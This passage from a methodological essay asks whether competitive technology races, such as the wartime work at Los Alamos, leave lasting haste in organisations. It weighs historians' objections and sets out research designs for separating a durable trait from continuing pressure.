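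How much work a habit takes also affects whether it survives. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which the three members of a group each chose a number, without communicating, and tried to make the numbers add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters gave some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced one member at a time for 11 generations. By the fourth generation, the groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one. The groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, even though others were just as easy. The experimenters taught every newcomer the group's procedure, which makes it less surprising that the easy procedures survived and more surprising that the complicated ones didn't.

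If this carries over to organisations, the habits formed in a race should fade at different rates. Working every weekend is tiring, and people will probably stop when they can. Skipping a review saves effort, and reinstating it takes effort, so that habit could persist even if nobody defends it. An organisation might then lose the speed it had in the race but keep the lower standard of care.

### Indian weaving firms after nine years

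*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) followed up on a randomised experiment that had changed management practices in some Indian weaving plants nine years earlier. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but their management still differed from that of the control plants by a large and statistically significant margin.

If the practices were lost at a steady rate, their half-life was about nine years. This figure is rough, because a trait's half-life is the time its gap from the outside norm takes to halve, and the control plants may have changed too. But it is of the same order as the 6.6 years in the first row of the calculation.

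Manager turnover and a lack of time among directors were among the most common reasons for dropping a practice. The first suggests that many practices depended on particular people and ended when they left. The second is closer to the capability trap. Many practices had also spread within firms but few between them, so a firm seems to pass habits to its own plants much more readily than to its competitors.

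The experiment is unusually good evidence that a temporary episode can leave a lasting difference, because plants were chosen at random for the intervention and selection cannot easily explain the gap. Present incentives may explain part of it, since plants benefit from keeping useful practices. They cannot explain all of it, because the control plants could have gained the same benefits and still lagged behind nine years later. The result is harder to apply to races, because the experiment gave firms practices that were meant to help them, some of which would have been worth keeping under any conditions. Haste after a race may have no such benefit and fade faster than the nine-year half-life suggests, or it may save effort, as an easy procedure does, and last longer.

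### What managers carry with them

People who leave an organisation may keep the traits they learned there. Schoar and Zuo (2011), in *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, examined whether American chief executives still showed the effects of the economy in which they had started work, on average about two decades earlier. They checked for a recession in the year each executive turned 24, the most common age for starting a first job, rather than the year the executive actually started, because ambitious graduates might wait out a recession.

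They studied management style by comparing how firms changed when they switched between a chief executive who had started in a recession and one who had not, using a sample of 4,152 chief executives. Under the recession starters, firms spent less on equipment and on research, each by about 0.4% of total assets a year. They also borrowed less and had lower overheads and less volatile share prices, but their return on assets was no different. These differences were much the same whether or not the economy was in recession at the time, which suggests they came from the executives' disposition.

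Schoar and Zuo caution that boards choose their chief executives, and a board that wants to cut costs may pick someone known for cutting them. They found no significant shift in policy in the year before the appointment, so the new executive was at least needed to carry out the change. Recessions may also alter who goes into management. Executives who started their careers in recessions had similar degrees from similar universities to those who didn't, but the two groups could have differed in unrecorded ways.

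The first employer seems to be part of the explanation. Managers who started their careers in recessions more often began at small or private firms. Accounting for this removed about half of the difference in the size of the firms they eventually ran, but Schoar and Zuo did not repeat the test for management style. Earlier work by Graham and Narasimhan, as Schoar and Zuo describe it, also suggests that such a trait can belong to the manager without becoming part of the company. Companies whose presidents had led them through the Great Depression cut their debt afterwards, then borrowed more in the 1940s once those presidents had left.

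In an additional test, Schoar and Zuo looked separately at managers who had started work at the peak of a boom and found no significant effects on any outcome they examined. This weighs against the idea that people who start work in a race will be hasty for life, because a well-funded race is more like a boom than a recession, though it is not the same as either. Managers may form lasting habits when money is scarce but not when it is plentiful, or booms may differ too little from ordinary years for the effect to show.

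If people do carry a race's habits to new employers, the trait's half-life becomes harder to interpret. Suppose hundreds of engineers leave a racing laboratory for senior jobs across the industry, and other firms start to work as the laboratory did. The gap between the laboratory and the rest of the industry shrinks, although the laboratory has not become more careful. A study that compared the laboratory only with other firms would record the trait as fading while it was spreading. Researchers therefore need a standard that does not change with the industry, such as the number of checks staff completed on each project before, during and after the race.

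## Why historians call the claim untestable, and the replies

Suppose a researcher counts the safety checks on every project before, during and after a race, and finds that the number fell and stayed low. Some historians would still not conclude that the race had changed the organisation. Their objections, and similar ones from economists and management scholars, would apply to almost any evidence, so they need to be answered first. Most of these critics were writing about other subjects: alternative histories of wars, theories of how technologies become entrenched, statistical studies of regions over centuries, and accounts of how founders shape firms.

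### Nobody can observe the organisation without the race

The claim that a race made a laboratory hasty implies a counterfactual, that the laboratory would have been less hasty without the race. Historians work from records, and there are none of how the laboratory would have behaved without the race. If this objection is correct, no amount of archival work can establish the claim.

Several prominent British historians rejected counterfactuals outright. E. H. Carr dismissed those about the Russian Revolution as "a parlour game with the might-have-beens of history", quoted in the philosopher Daniel Nolan's *Why Historians (And Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals*. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that a historian "should never deal in speculation about what did not happen". Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, cites Taylor and lists E. P. Thompson as another opponent.

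Richard Evans made a longer case in his book *Altered Pasts*. According to Gellately's (2014) review, Evans objects that writers of alternative history stretch probabilities to breaking point and rewrite the past to suit their present politics. A study of races could easily go wrong in this way. Someone who dislikes arms races will imagine that Los Alamos would otherwise have been careful, while an admirer of Slotin will imagine that he would have been just as bold in peacetime, and no document can prove either of them wrong.

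The usual reply is that historians who make causal claims are already committed to counterfactuals. A historian who writes that wartime urgency led Los Alamos to assemble plutonium by hand normally means that the laboratory would have done it differently without the urgency. Historians can hardly give up causal claims, since, as Nolan points out, even treating a document as evidence involves a judgement about what caused someone to write it. Lebow concludes that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, because both depend on their assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence.

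Nolan points out that one thing can cause another even if the effect would have happened anyway, which many defenders of counterfactuals miss. An ugly building can spoil a skyline even if another would soon have spoiled it. Likewise, a race could have caused a laboratory's haste even if a shortage of equipment would have produced the same haste without it. Showing that the laboratory would have been hasty anyway does not strictly rule out the race as a cause, but it removes most of the practical interest in the claim, because avoiding the race would not have prevented the haste.

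If counterfactuals are unavoidable, historians still have to decide which ones to believe. The political scientist James Fearon proposed conditions for this in papers published in 1991 and 1996. The imagined change has to be compatible with the other facts the argument relies on. A theory or a known regularity, and not only the author's intuition, has to connect the change to the result. The chain of steps between them should also be short. If an argument has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole chain is only 33% likely.

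Lebow thinks many of the criteria social scientists have proposed for counterfactuals are too restrictive. He also sees a contradiction in Fearon's criteria. Fearon accepts that "miracle counterfactuals", which imagine changes that could not have happened, are sometimes useful, yet he requires counterfactuals to follow from theory.

One counterfactual about Los Alamos is that if Washington had never feared a German bomb, the laboratory would have assembled plutonium by remote control in 1946. This fails the compatibility test, because without that fear there might have been no laboratory. It also requires a long chain of guesses about three years of work. Another counterfactual is that if the laboratory had banned assembly by hand after Daghlian's accident in August 1945, Slotin would not have been holding the beryllium shell the following May. This one is stronger because the chain is short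 and a regularity supports it, since such an order did stop the practice in 1946.

But the second counterfactual helps us understand a rule, not the race. Fearon's conditions suit small questions about short periods, and a lasting trait, by definition, persists for years. Gellately describes a similar limit in ordinary historical practice. Historians may usefully ask what was at stake when Stalin turned down Marshall Plan aid, but go too far if they then imagine a whole post-war world without a Cold War.

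Over long periods, comparing real organisations works better than imagining what would have happened otherwise. In the Indian weaving experiment, the control plants showed how the treated plants would probably have been managed without the intervention. Technology races have no randomly chosen control groups, so a researcher has to show that the organisations being compared were similar before the race.

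Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, gives an example of why earlier differences matter. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that Germans who had lived under communism favoured redistribution more than West Germans did, and attributed the difference to the regime. Later work found that the two parts of Germany already differed before 1945. In the East, fewer people had attended church, more women had worked and more voters had supported the Communists. Communist rule may therefore have preserved or widened an old difference instead of creating one. Similarly, if a laboratory was already hasty before its race, its haste afterwards can't simply be attributed to the race.

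### The concepts can fit any outcome

A claim is testable only if some possible finding would count against it, and theories of lasting traits often fail to say what that finding would be. *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (Favero, Finotto and Moretti, 2016) reports earlier reviewers' view that an imprint can persist, grow stronger, decay or turn into something else. If a laboratory that was hasty during a race stays hasty afterwards, the imprint has persisted. If it gets hastier, the imprint has grown stronger, and if it slows down, the imprint has decayed. If it now rushes its paperwork instead of its experiments, the imprint has changed form. Each description could be correct, but no record of the laboratory's conduct could show that there had never been an imprint.

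Management scholars have made this complaint most sharply about path dependence. Vergne and Durand (2010), in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, concluded that path dependence "is not yet a theory" because it does not systematically relate identified variables as causes and effects. They also complained that researchers use the term for both a self-reinforcing process and the state of being stuck that may result. Rixen and Viola, in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, add that true path dependence is rarer than the empirical literature suggests, and that stretching the term hides other explanations. With races, the explanation most likely to be hidden is continuing pressure. Critics of accident inquiries make a similar complaint about the word "culture".

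Vergne and Durand proposed a stricter definition of path dependence. The starting conditions must have only a weak influence on the outcome. A chance event then selects one of several paths, a self-reinforcing mechanism keeps the process on it, and the process ends in lock-in, a state that only an outside shock can break. They thought historical case studies could not establish that all these conditions were met, and recommended simulations, experiments and counterfactual investigation.

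Chance is the hardest part to demonstrate. In an earlier paper, *Chance and necessity revisited*, Vergne imagines customers choosing one after another between technologies A and B. If twenty in a row choose B, the run may count, under the theory, as the accident that started the path. A fair coin would produce that run about once in a million tries, as often as any other particular sequence of twenty. Yet most people would suspect that B's promoters had done something clever, and Vergne thinks researchers are unlikely ever to prove that such a pattern arose by chance.

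In *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010) rejected most of the stricter definition. One of Vergne and Durand's examples of chance was the return of William Shockley, a founder of the semiconductor industry, to Palo Alto in the 1950s. Garud and colleagues replied that Shockley went there after failing to find accommodating investors on the East Coast, and that Frederick Terman, who attracted him, was determined to build an electronics industry around Stanford. Both men acted deliberately, so it is unclear what was accidental about the result.

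Garud and colleagues treat the other conditions in the same way. In their view, people choose which parts of the past count as the starting point, and companies deliberately set up the mechanisms that reinforce their position, as Sun Microsystems did when it promoted Java. They argue that whether a technology is locked in depends on how long one is willing to wait, since even the standard keyboard may give way to voice recognition. They also doubt that simulations are more objective than case studies, because the researcher decides how much chance and reinforcement to include.

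This is a good criticism of Vergne and Durand's tests, but it does not make path dependence any easier to test. Garud and colleagues prefer to follow people as they try to shape events, which is a different project from testing path dependence. Their argument is also a problem for the claim about races. If managers cultivate haste after a race because it still benefits them, we should call it a strategy rather than a disposition.

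A better reply is that the claim about races, unlike path dependence, does not require the race to be an accident or the trait it leaves to be permanent. It requires only that haste fall more slowly than the pressure that produced it. To make this testable, a researcher has to say in advance how slowly haste will fall. If the predicted half-life is at least five years, at least a quarter of the gap between the organisation and the outside norm should remain after ten years. If only 5% remains, the prediction has failed. Without a prediction, a researcher could treat the same 5% as evidence of a trait with a half-life of 2.3 years.

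### The years in between

If a study measures a race at one date and an organisation's conduct twenty years later, something that happened in between, such as a new director, a merger or a second race, might explain the conduct better. The economic historian Gareth Austin called skipping the intervening years the "compression of history" in a 2008 critique of work on why some former colonies are poor. Kipping and Üsdiken, whom Favero and colleagues quote, make the same complaint about research on imprinting. They say that researchers look back from the present to a "stylized past" and show little interest in what happened between the two.

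The largest debate about such inferences concerns persistence studies, which statistically link a past event to outcomes long afterwards. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, credit these studies with many profound insights but list five common faults, all of which a careless study of technology races could have.

| Fault | What it could look like in a study of races |
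|---|---|
| Ignoring institutional change | Treating Los Alamos as equally hasty throughout the 1940s, although an order stopped assembly by hand in 1946 |
| Vague mechanisms | Blaming "wartime habits" for later accidents without showing who taught them to whom |
| Too little use of historical sources, or misuse of them | Relying on memoirs when test logs survive |
| Compression of history | Comparing 1945 with 1965 and leaving out the years between |
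| Neglect of geography | Crediting the race with a habit that came from working at a remote site |

Kaliningrad, a Russian territory that was German until 1945, shows how easily a vague mechanism can mislead. In a study that Voth discusses, Fritsch and colleagues found that patterns of self-employment within industries there were broadly similar in 1925 and 2010, although almost the entire population had changed. They suggested that the new residents had recognised the area's scope for small business and passed this awareness on to later generations. Voth thinks it more likely that the Soviets repaired the existing factories and that geography favoured the same industries as before. Once the analysis controlled for the industries present in 1925, earlier self-employment no longer significantly predicted self-employment in 2010. Similarly, a weapons laboratory keeps its buildings and dangerous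 materials after a race, and these can cause accidents whatever the staff have learned.

Another dispute is whether many persistence results are real. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a hundred towns do not provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Two unrelated things that both vary gradually across a map can appear strongly connected. In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) tested 27 published studies with spatial noise, meaningless artificial data that give neighbouring places similar values. In most cases, replacing the historical cause with noise improved the statistical fit. When Kelly replaced the modern outcome with noise instead, the historical cause could still appear to explain it at high levels of significance.

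Voth answered that Kelly had tested the simplest version of each result and ignored the fuller versions in the same papers. One of the studies, by Becker and Woessmann, linked Protestantism to higher education levels in nineteenth-century Prussia. In the simplest version, noise explained education better than the share of Protestants did 56% of the time. When Voth included the original controls, such as distance from Berlin and differences between 35 districts, that fell to 1%. He found similar improvements in most of the studies he re-ran. Voth was defending some of his own work, including a study linking medieval pogroms to anti-Jewish violence in Germany in the 1920s and 1930s, but he published his data and code so that others could check his results.

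In *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, Kelly proposed testing whether a historical cause predicts outcomes better than random noise with the same spatial structure. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) added a new regression procedure and two further tests, but Conley and Kelly still suspected that unusually strong results might reflect spurious correlation. Voth has shown that at least some persistence findings survive better controls. Kelly's warning still applies to any study without such checks.

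Studies of races have a version of the same problem even without a map, because organisations in one race share a period, a sponsor and often the same staff. A common approximation for groups of equal size is:

effective number of organisations = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here n is the number of organisations, m is the number in each race, and r is how closely organisations in the same race resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With ten firms from each of four races and r at 0.5, the effective number is about seven. If firms in the same race are identical in the relevant respects, it is four. A study could therefore have thousands of employee records and still contain very little information about how races affect organisations.

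Researchers can also find a pattern by chance if they search for long enough. If they test 20 historical events against 20 unrelated modern outcomes, about 20 of the 400 pairs will look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Voth suspects that journals hide this problem by rarely publishing studies that find nothing. He gives the example of witch-hunts, which could plausibly have left lasting effects on attitudes to women, though he knows of no paper that reports such an effect. He proposes that researchers register their hypotheses before they look at the data. He also trusts a study more when it measures the same thing at both dates. For a technology race, that means comparing the tests an organisation skipped during the race with those it skipped thirty years later, rather than comparing wartime spending with later accidents.

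A study can overstate a real effect if the trait has mostly faded. Suppose only a tenth of a laboratory's wartime haste remains. Some of its present accidents may result from damage done in the war, such as badly built equipment. A study that attributes all its present accidents to the remaining haste will greatly exaggerate the danger of present haste. Casey and Klemp worked out a correction for this error. According to Voth, it reduces the estimate in the Prussian study by 9%, and the estimate in a famous study of colonial institutions and income by 45%.

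Researchers can often remedy compression when they study technology races. Many persistence studies span centuries for which few records survive, while the aftermath of a modern race lasts years or decades and usually leaves budgets, schedules and accident reports. Slotin's accident happened only nine months after the end of the war, and a historian can follow much of what the laboratory did in that time. If haste remained high in each year after the race, even though budgets and deadlines had eased, the charge of compression would be much weaker.

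### The imprint may be a story told later

People who took part in a race change their account of it over time. Favero and colleagues argue that an accepted interpretation of the past imprints an organisation, rather than the past itself. A founder persuades colleagues to accept an account of how the firm succeeded and what it should therefore do. Later, people add episodes that suit the account and drop those that contradict it. When conditions change, rivals inside the firm offer a different history to support a different plan. Staff who say they work fast because of the race may therefore be repeating a story that a manager revived last year to justify a new deadline.

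An Austrian example shows that a revived memory can look like a continuous one in the data. Ottoman armies advanced on Vienna in 1529 and 1683 and devastated many towns on the way. Ochsner and Roesel, whose study Voth describes, found that these towns were no more right-wing than others for most of the twentieth century. After 2005, the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkish membership of the European Union and revived the memory of the sieges. The party then did especially well in the towns that had suffered. Researchers who compared only the sieges with recent votes would have found a strong link and mistaken it for more than three centuries of continuous hostility.

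Later writers can also impose a story that the participants would not have recognised. Favero and colleagues report that Kipping and Üsdiken criticised the imprinting study of the Paris Opera for applying modern ideas such as "stakeholder power" to the seventeenth century. Favero and colleagues think this mistake is likely whenever researchers treat the past as a fixed variable that matters only for what remains of it today.

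The Los Alamos case is open to the same doubt. The New Yorker and Paxton both linked assembly by hand to wartime urgency, but only decades later, when the outcome was well known. People who know an outcome tend to see it as inevitable. If the shell had not slipped, Slotin's demonstration would have been another without incident, and few people would now ask how the war had affected his working habits. Nolan reports Lebow's argument, which has some experimental support, that this bias shrinks when people consider how events might have gone differently. He also warns that doing so could lead them to overestimate the role of chance in history.

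Favero and colleagues recommend studying imprinting by comparing the conflicting accounts people gave while the organisation's direction was in dispute, since these usually disappear once one side has won. Garud and colleagues also advise researchers to put themselves at the time of the events and to use notes participants made then. By this standard, Schreiber's report, written a week after the accident, is better evidence than Feynman's interview in 1981. A log of how many tests the staff skipped is better still, because it does not depend on how anyone explained the skipping.

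A story told later can also change behaviour. If managers in 1960 persuade their engineers that the laboratory won the war by cutting corners, and the engineers then cut corners, the race has influenced them through the way it is remembered. This differs from a habit that never went away, which should appear in the records for every year since the race. A revived habit should disappear from the records and then return when someone has a reason to revive it, as in Austria.

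Favero and colleagues also hold that an imprint lasts only if people keep renewing it. Researchers can therefore look for who told newcomers about the race and what those people wanted from the newcomers. But renewal cannot be the whole explanation, because habits built into tools last without it.

### What the objections rule out

None of these objections shows that a race cannot leave a lasting trait. The problem of counterfactuals rules out certainty about any single organisation, because nobody can rerun its history without the race. The problem is most serious for organisations that a race created, such as Los Alamos, because there may be no sensible answer to how they would have behaved without one. Researchers can still compare laboratories founded during races with those founded at quieter times, but this only provides evidence about laboratories in general.

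The objection about stretched concepts is fatal to any version of the claim that does not specify which trait should last, for roughly how long and compared with what. Better data cannot rescue such a version, because no finding could contradict it. The other two objections apply to weak studies. Researchers can largely answer them with records from before the race and from every year after it, provided they do not depend on what participants said decades later. The small number of races would remain a problem even with better archives.

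In *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985), the historian Walter McDougall argued that the space race turned the American government towards technocracy, by which he meant state management of technological change as a permanent institution. He was writing about a government rather than a laboratory's safety habits, but his claim raises the same questions about cause. Washington had already organised science on a vast scale during the Second World War, so part of the change came before the space race. The Cold War also continued for two decades after the Moon landing, and could have kept the new institutions in place by itself.

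## Research designs that separate a lasting trait from continuing pressure

An organisation that has raced for ten years is often still racing, so its past and its present pressure are hard to tell apart. Researchers can start with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors while the others stay fixed. A simple version is:

haste = a + b × present pressure + c × competitive history + error

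Haste could be measured as the number of safety checks skipped per 100 required. Competitive history is how much competition the organisation has faced, for example the sum of the pressure in each past year. Older years probably matter less, so a researcher can give them less weight. The coefficient b measures how haste responds to current pressure, and c measures the extra haste that comes with more competitive history at the same current pressure. If c is zero, two organisations under equal current pressure show equal haste, whatever their histories.

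Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, built history-dependent models for two markets in the computer industry to test a theory of Red Queen competition, in which each rival's improvement forces the others to improve in turn. They studied organisational failure and change, not haste. However, they also argue that managers who have survived competition misjudge how well their organisation can change, which is one way a history of racing could lead to risk-taking.

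### How badly measured pressure can look like a trait

A positive c is evidence of a disposition only if the researcher has measured present pressure well. In this invented example, history has no effect, and each current rival and each current sponsor deadline adds two skipped checks per 100.

| Laboratory | Took part in an earlier race | Rivals now | Sponsor deadlines now | Skipped checks per 100 |
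|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| B | Yes | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| C | No | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| D | No | 5 | 1 | 12 |

If the researcher counts rivals but doesn't know about the deadlines, the regression gives 2 skipped checks as a baseline, 2 more for each rival and 6 more for having raced. These estimates fit all four laboratories perfectly, but the 6 is entirely due to the demanding sponsors that the former racers still have, not to their past. Adding a hundred more laboratories with the same pattern would make the researcher more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

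Random errors in measured pressure cause a similar problem, even if they are as often too high as too low. Suppose haste depends only on present pressure, history and true pressure have a correlation of 0.6, and the errors have half the variance of true pressure. The estimated effect of pressure is then only 56% of the real effect. Because history is also an indirect measure of pressure, the regression gives it a coefficient 26% as large as the real effect of pressure (with history and true pressure on the same scale), when the right answer is zero.

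It therefore helps to use several measures of pressure, such as rivals, budgets, delivery dates and the penalties for missing them, and add them to the regression one at a time. If c shrinks with each addition, it would probably shrink further with better data.

But a researcher can also control for too much. An organisation that tends to hurry may promise early delivery, creating its own deadlines. Holding those deadlines fixed would hide some of the trait's effect. Researchers should therefore control for deadlines that a sponsor imposes and deal separately with those that staff volunteered for.

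A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, can help researchers decide what to control for. Rodolphe Durand and Eero Vaara recommended such graphs for research on business strategy in 2009. For a race, the graph would show two routes to later haste, one through habits formed during the race and one through surviving contracts that create present pressure. It would also show a third possible cause, the organisation's temperament before the race, which could have led it both to join the race and to act hastily later. To isolate the effect of habits, a researcher has to account for the pressure from contracts and the earlier temperament.

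*Models of causal inference*, a reply to Durand and Vaara, objects that such graphs rest on the Markov condition, which it argues strategy research invariably violates. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing except its own effects can give us more information about it. An unrecorded telephone call from a sponsor that made two laboratories hurry would violate the condition, because the graph would omit a common cause of their haste. The objection is serious if researchers calculate effects from the graph. It matters less if they use the graph only to decide which records to look for, since doing so might lead them to discover such a call.

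### Comparing organisations when pressure drops

When pressure drops for every organisation at once, as when a treaty ends a race, researchers can compare changes instead of levels. Suppose some laboratories had raced for ten years and others had joined only in the final year. The table shows the number of skipped checks per 100.

| | Last year of the race | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
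| Ten-year racers | 30 | 22 | −8 |
| Latecomers | 28 | 12 | −16 |

The difference in differences is −8 − (−16) = 8, meaning that the ten-year racers cut their skipped checks by eight fewer than the latecomers did. If both groups lost the same amount of pressure and only present pressure mattered, their skipped checks should have fallen by about the same amount, so this result suggests a disposition. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as more dangerous work, and anything that affected both equally, such as a new safety law.

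Taking the difference in differences also removes a lasting trait that adds the same amount of haste under all conditions. Suppose long racing had added eight skipped checks both before and after the treaty. The ten-year racers would have gone from 36 skipped checks to 20, and the latecomers from 28 to 12. Both would have fallen by 16, so the difference in differences would be zero despite the lasting trait. The design detects a trait only if strong pressure had hidden it by making everyone hurry, or if the trait makes haste fall less when pressure falls.

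Records from before the race solve this problem. Suppose they show that both groups skipped 10 checks per 100. The ten-year racers are then now 10 above that level and the latecomers 2 above it, so the difference of eight reappears. Without such records, a result of zero is not good evidence against a disposition.

The design's greatest weakness is that the treaty may not have reduced pressure equally for all laboratories. Those that raced for longer may have larger payrolls, more unfinished contracts and more neglected equipment, which could keep them under more pressure. Researchers can check whether the two groups changed in similar ways when pressure rose or fell slightly in earlier years. They should also follow the same laboratories throughout, including any that closed, because the closure of careful laboratories can keep the average high.

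The choice between absolute and percentage scales can also affect the comparison. If one group cuts its skipped checks from 40 to 20 and the other from 20 to 10, the first has improved more in absolute terms, but both have improved by 50%. In the table above, the ten-year racers improved less on both scales.

### Comparing founding cohorts

Researchers can also compare organisations founded during a race with others founded before or after it, at a time when all of them face the same conditions. Boeker's comparison of older and younger semiconductor firms is one example.

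The cohorts also differ in age. In 1970 a firm founded in 1955 was 15 years old and one founded in 1965 was five. Older firms may have more routines or more money regardless of how they began. Comparing both at age ten means observing one in 1965 and the other in 1975, by which time conditions may have changed. Researchers can partly solve this by measuring the gap between 15-year-old and five-year-old firms in a similar industry that never had a race, then subtracting it from the gap between the cohorts. The remainder is the part that age doesn't explain. This works only if age has the same effect in both industries.

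Founders also choose when to start. People who like risk may be keener to found a firm during a race. If so, the cohorts differed from the start, and selection explains the gap between them. Comparing founders who started just before and just after an unexpected end to the race reduces this problem, because both groups made their plans under similar expectations. But the race had very little time to leave an imprint on those who started just before it ended.

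*Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, examines on a much larger scale whether early culture lasts, although it does not compare racing cohorts with others. They scored 6,917 companies from 2002 to 2021 on the language of innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork in earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. A company whose score was one standard deviation higher when it listed on the stock market later scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher, after controls. This effect hardly faded with time. It weakened somewhat, but did not disappear, once founders had left both the chief executive's post and the board.

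Li and colleagues also found the pattern among companies that had left the stock market, so it isn't just a feature of the survivors. Continuing pressure is harder to exclude. Fixed differences between companies accounted for 86% of the variation in culture, but these include anything constant about a company's surroundings as well as its character. A drug company might talk about quality for twenty years because regulators checked it throughout. To show a lasting trait, the researchers would need to see the culture persist after the surroundings changed. They found that culture was fairly stable through financial distress, large acquisitions and changes of chief executive, which is some evidence of a lasting trait, although none of these is the end of a race. A score for talking about integrity is also a very different measure from a count of skipped tests.

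Whether a study finds a lasting trait also depends on how specific the trait is. Alexy, Poetz and colleagues (2021) followed eight young ventures and found that their specific organisational arrangements changed often, while the founders' more abstract organising principles changed less. A cohort study that compared approval forms might therefore find no imprint, even if a study of founders' principles would find one in the same firms. Researchers need to decide which of the two they are testing before they see the data, because otherwise they can choose whichever happened to last.

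### Following people who leave

People who leave a racing organisation for jobs outside the race face the same present conditions as their new colleagues. If they still skip more checks than those colleagues, pressure at the new workplace is unlikely to be the reason. Studies of migration use the same logic. *Cultural Roots of Entrepreneurship* examined 65,323 children of immigrants, of 52 ancestries, who were born and raised in the United States. Those whose parents came from countries with a strong entrepreneurial culture were more likely to be entrepreneurs, although all of them lived in the same country.

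Ahn and Greve (2024), in *Cultural Spawning*, applied this idea to founders who bring the culture of a former employer, the "parent", into a start-up. They studied American technology start-ups in CrunchBase, a database of young companies. To measure culture, they used language-processing software to identify cultural elements in employees' reviews on the website Glassdoor. Similar elements in reviews of the parent and the start-up suggest that the founder brought some of the parent's culture to the start-up.

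They predicted a stronger transfer when the founder had worked at the parent for longer, and when the parent's culture was more coherent and more unusual compared with other organisations. They found that transfer does occur, and that both coherence and unusualness affect it. A racing laboratory could easily have a coherent and unusual culture, so its habits may transfer more strongly than those of an ordinary firm. Studying unusual elements also makes it safer to infer that a start-up got them from its parent, because it could have picked up common ones anywhere.

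*Falling Not Far from the Tree* used surveys and official registers to compare practices, and found that a start-up's overlapped almost 10% more with its parent's than with those of other established firms. This difference is modest, and the practices that transferred best were clearly defined ones that suited a start-up. Speed also suits a start-up, but a founder who hurries there may have learned to do so during a race or may have investors who want quick results. Start-ups are therefore a poor place to test whether haste outlasts pressure, and a university department or an electricity company would be better.

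People also choose their employers, so those who joined a racing laboratory may have liked risk before they arrived and still liked it after they left. Acquisitions reduce this problem, because they give employees a new employer they did not choose. In *Founder Factories*, Derrien, Gonzales-Hishinuma and Landier (2026) scored employers by how often their former staff founded unusually large start-ups, then studied people whose firms had been bought. Among those who later founded start-ups, people who had worked for a higher-scoring buyer built companies with more employees and operations in more countries. The pattern was stronger for staff whose operations had been integrated, which fits learning on the job. But ambitious buyers may have looked for firms with ambitious staff.

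Li and colleagues studied chief executives who changed companies. Among those who had spent at least three years at each company, the new company's policies reflected the culture of the old one. But they also found that executives who fitted their new company badly were more likely to lose the job within three years. The three-year requirement therefore excludes many of the executives who brought a different culture with them, and boards may have hired the rest because the two companies were already alike.

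A negative result can also mislead. Ahn argues in *Agreeing to Be Different* that founders who come from employers with very different cultures settle their disagreements by adopting the culture everyone takes for granted. A start-up could therefore look ordinary even if each founder arrived with a strong habit. The design also misses traits that are built into tools and procedures rather than carried by people.

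### Tracing documents within one case

Process tracing follows a suspected cause step by step through the records of a single case. It suits technology races because there are few of them. A researcher works out what the records should show under each explanation, then looks for evidence that is more likely under one explanation than another.

A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to remain plausible. If an organisation has a lasting disposition to skip checks, people hired after the race should skip them too. Finding that they don't is very damaging to the claim, but finding that they do proves little, since present deadlines would affect them too. A smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim if passed but barely weakens it if failed. An example is a memo showing that a manager offered engineers two extra weeks without penalty, and that they declined and skipped a useful test anyway.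 Continuing pressure could hardly explain that choice, but few cases would leave such a memo, so its absence means little.

The calculation below starts from a 50% belief in a disposition and uses invented probabilities.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if there is a disposition | Chance if there is not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New staff skip checks too | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
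| Engineers decline free extra time | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The result depends heavily on the probabilities, which a researcher can adjust to get a preferred answer. Writing them down before opening the archive helps prevent this, as does considering what else could have produced the document. For example, Li and colleagues mention that Uber's new chief executive admitted in 2018, a year after taking over, that changing the company's aggressive culture was taking longer than he had hoped. Uber still had rivals and was preparing to list on the stock market, so we would expect such an admission with or without a lasting disposition.

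Schreiber's report on Slotin's demonstration is stronger evidence against continuing pressure, but Slotin's own boldness could explain the demonstration about as well as a laboratory habit could. Notes on how other members of the group handled the core in the spring of 1946 would help to separate these two explanations, though only for Los Alamos.

### When races affect organisations differently

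All the statistical designs produce an average, but a race may change some organisations a great deal and others hardly at all. *LATE for History* (Bisin and Moro, 2021) examines this problem in persistence studies, many of which use an instrument, an outside event that pushed some places towards the supposed cause and affected the outcome in no other way. The paper shows that the resulting estimate, a local average treatment effect (LATE), describes only the places where the event changed exposure to that cause.

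For example, imagine that a government offers racing contracts to half of an industry's firms at random.

| Type of firm | Share of firms | Lasting effect of racing on skipped checks per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Races with or without an offer | 20% | 12 |
| Races only if it gets an offer | 50% | 4 |
| Never races | 30% | 10, if it did race |

The offer raises the share of firms that race from 20% to 70%. The firms it persuades to race skip an average of 4 more checks each, so the average across all firms rises by 2. Dividing 2 by the 50-point increase in racing, or 0.5, gives an effect of 4. This is correct for firms that race only if they get an offer, but the average effect across all firms would be 7.4, and it is 12 for the firms most eager to race. With different numbers, the estimate could as easily be higher than the average effect across all firms. If some firms race only when they do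 not get an offer, perhaps to prove the government wrong, the estimate may not be the average effect for any group.

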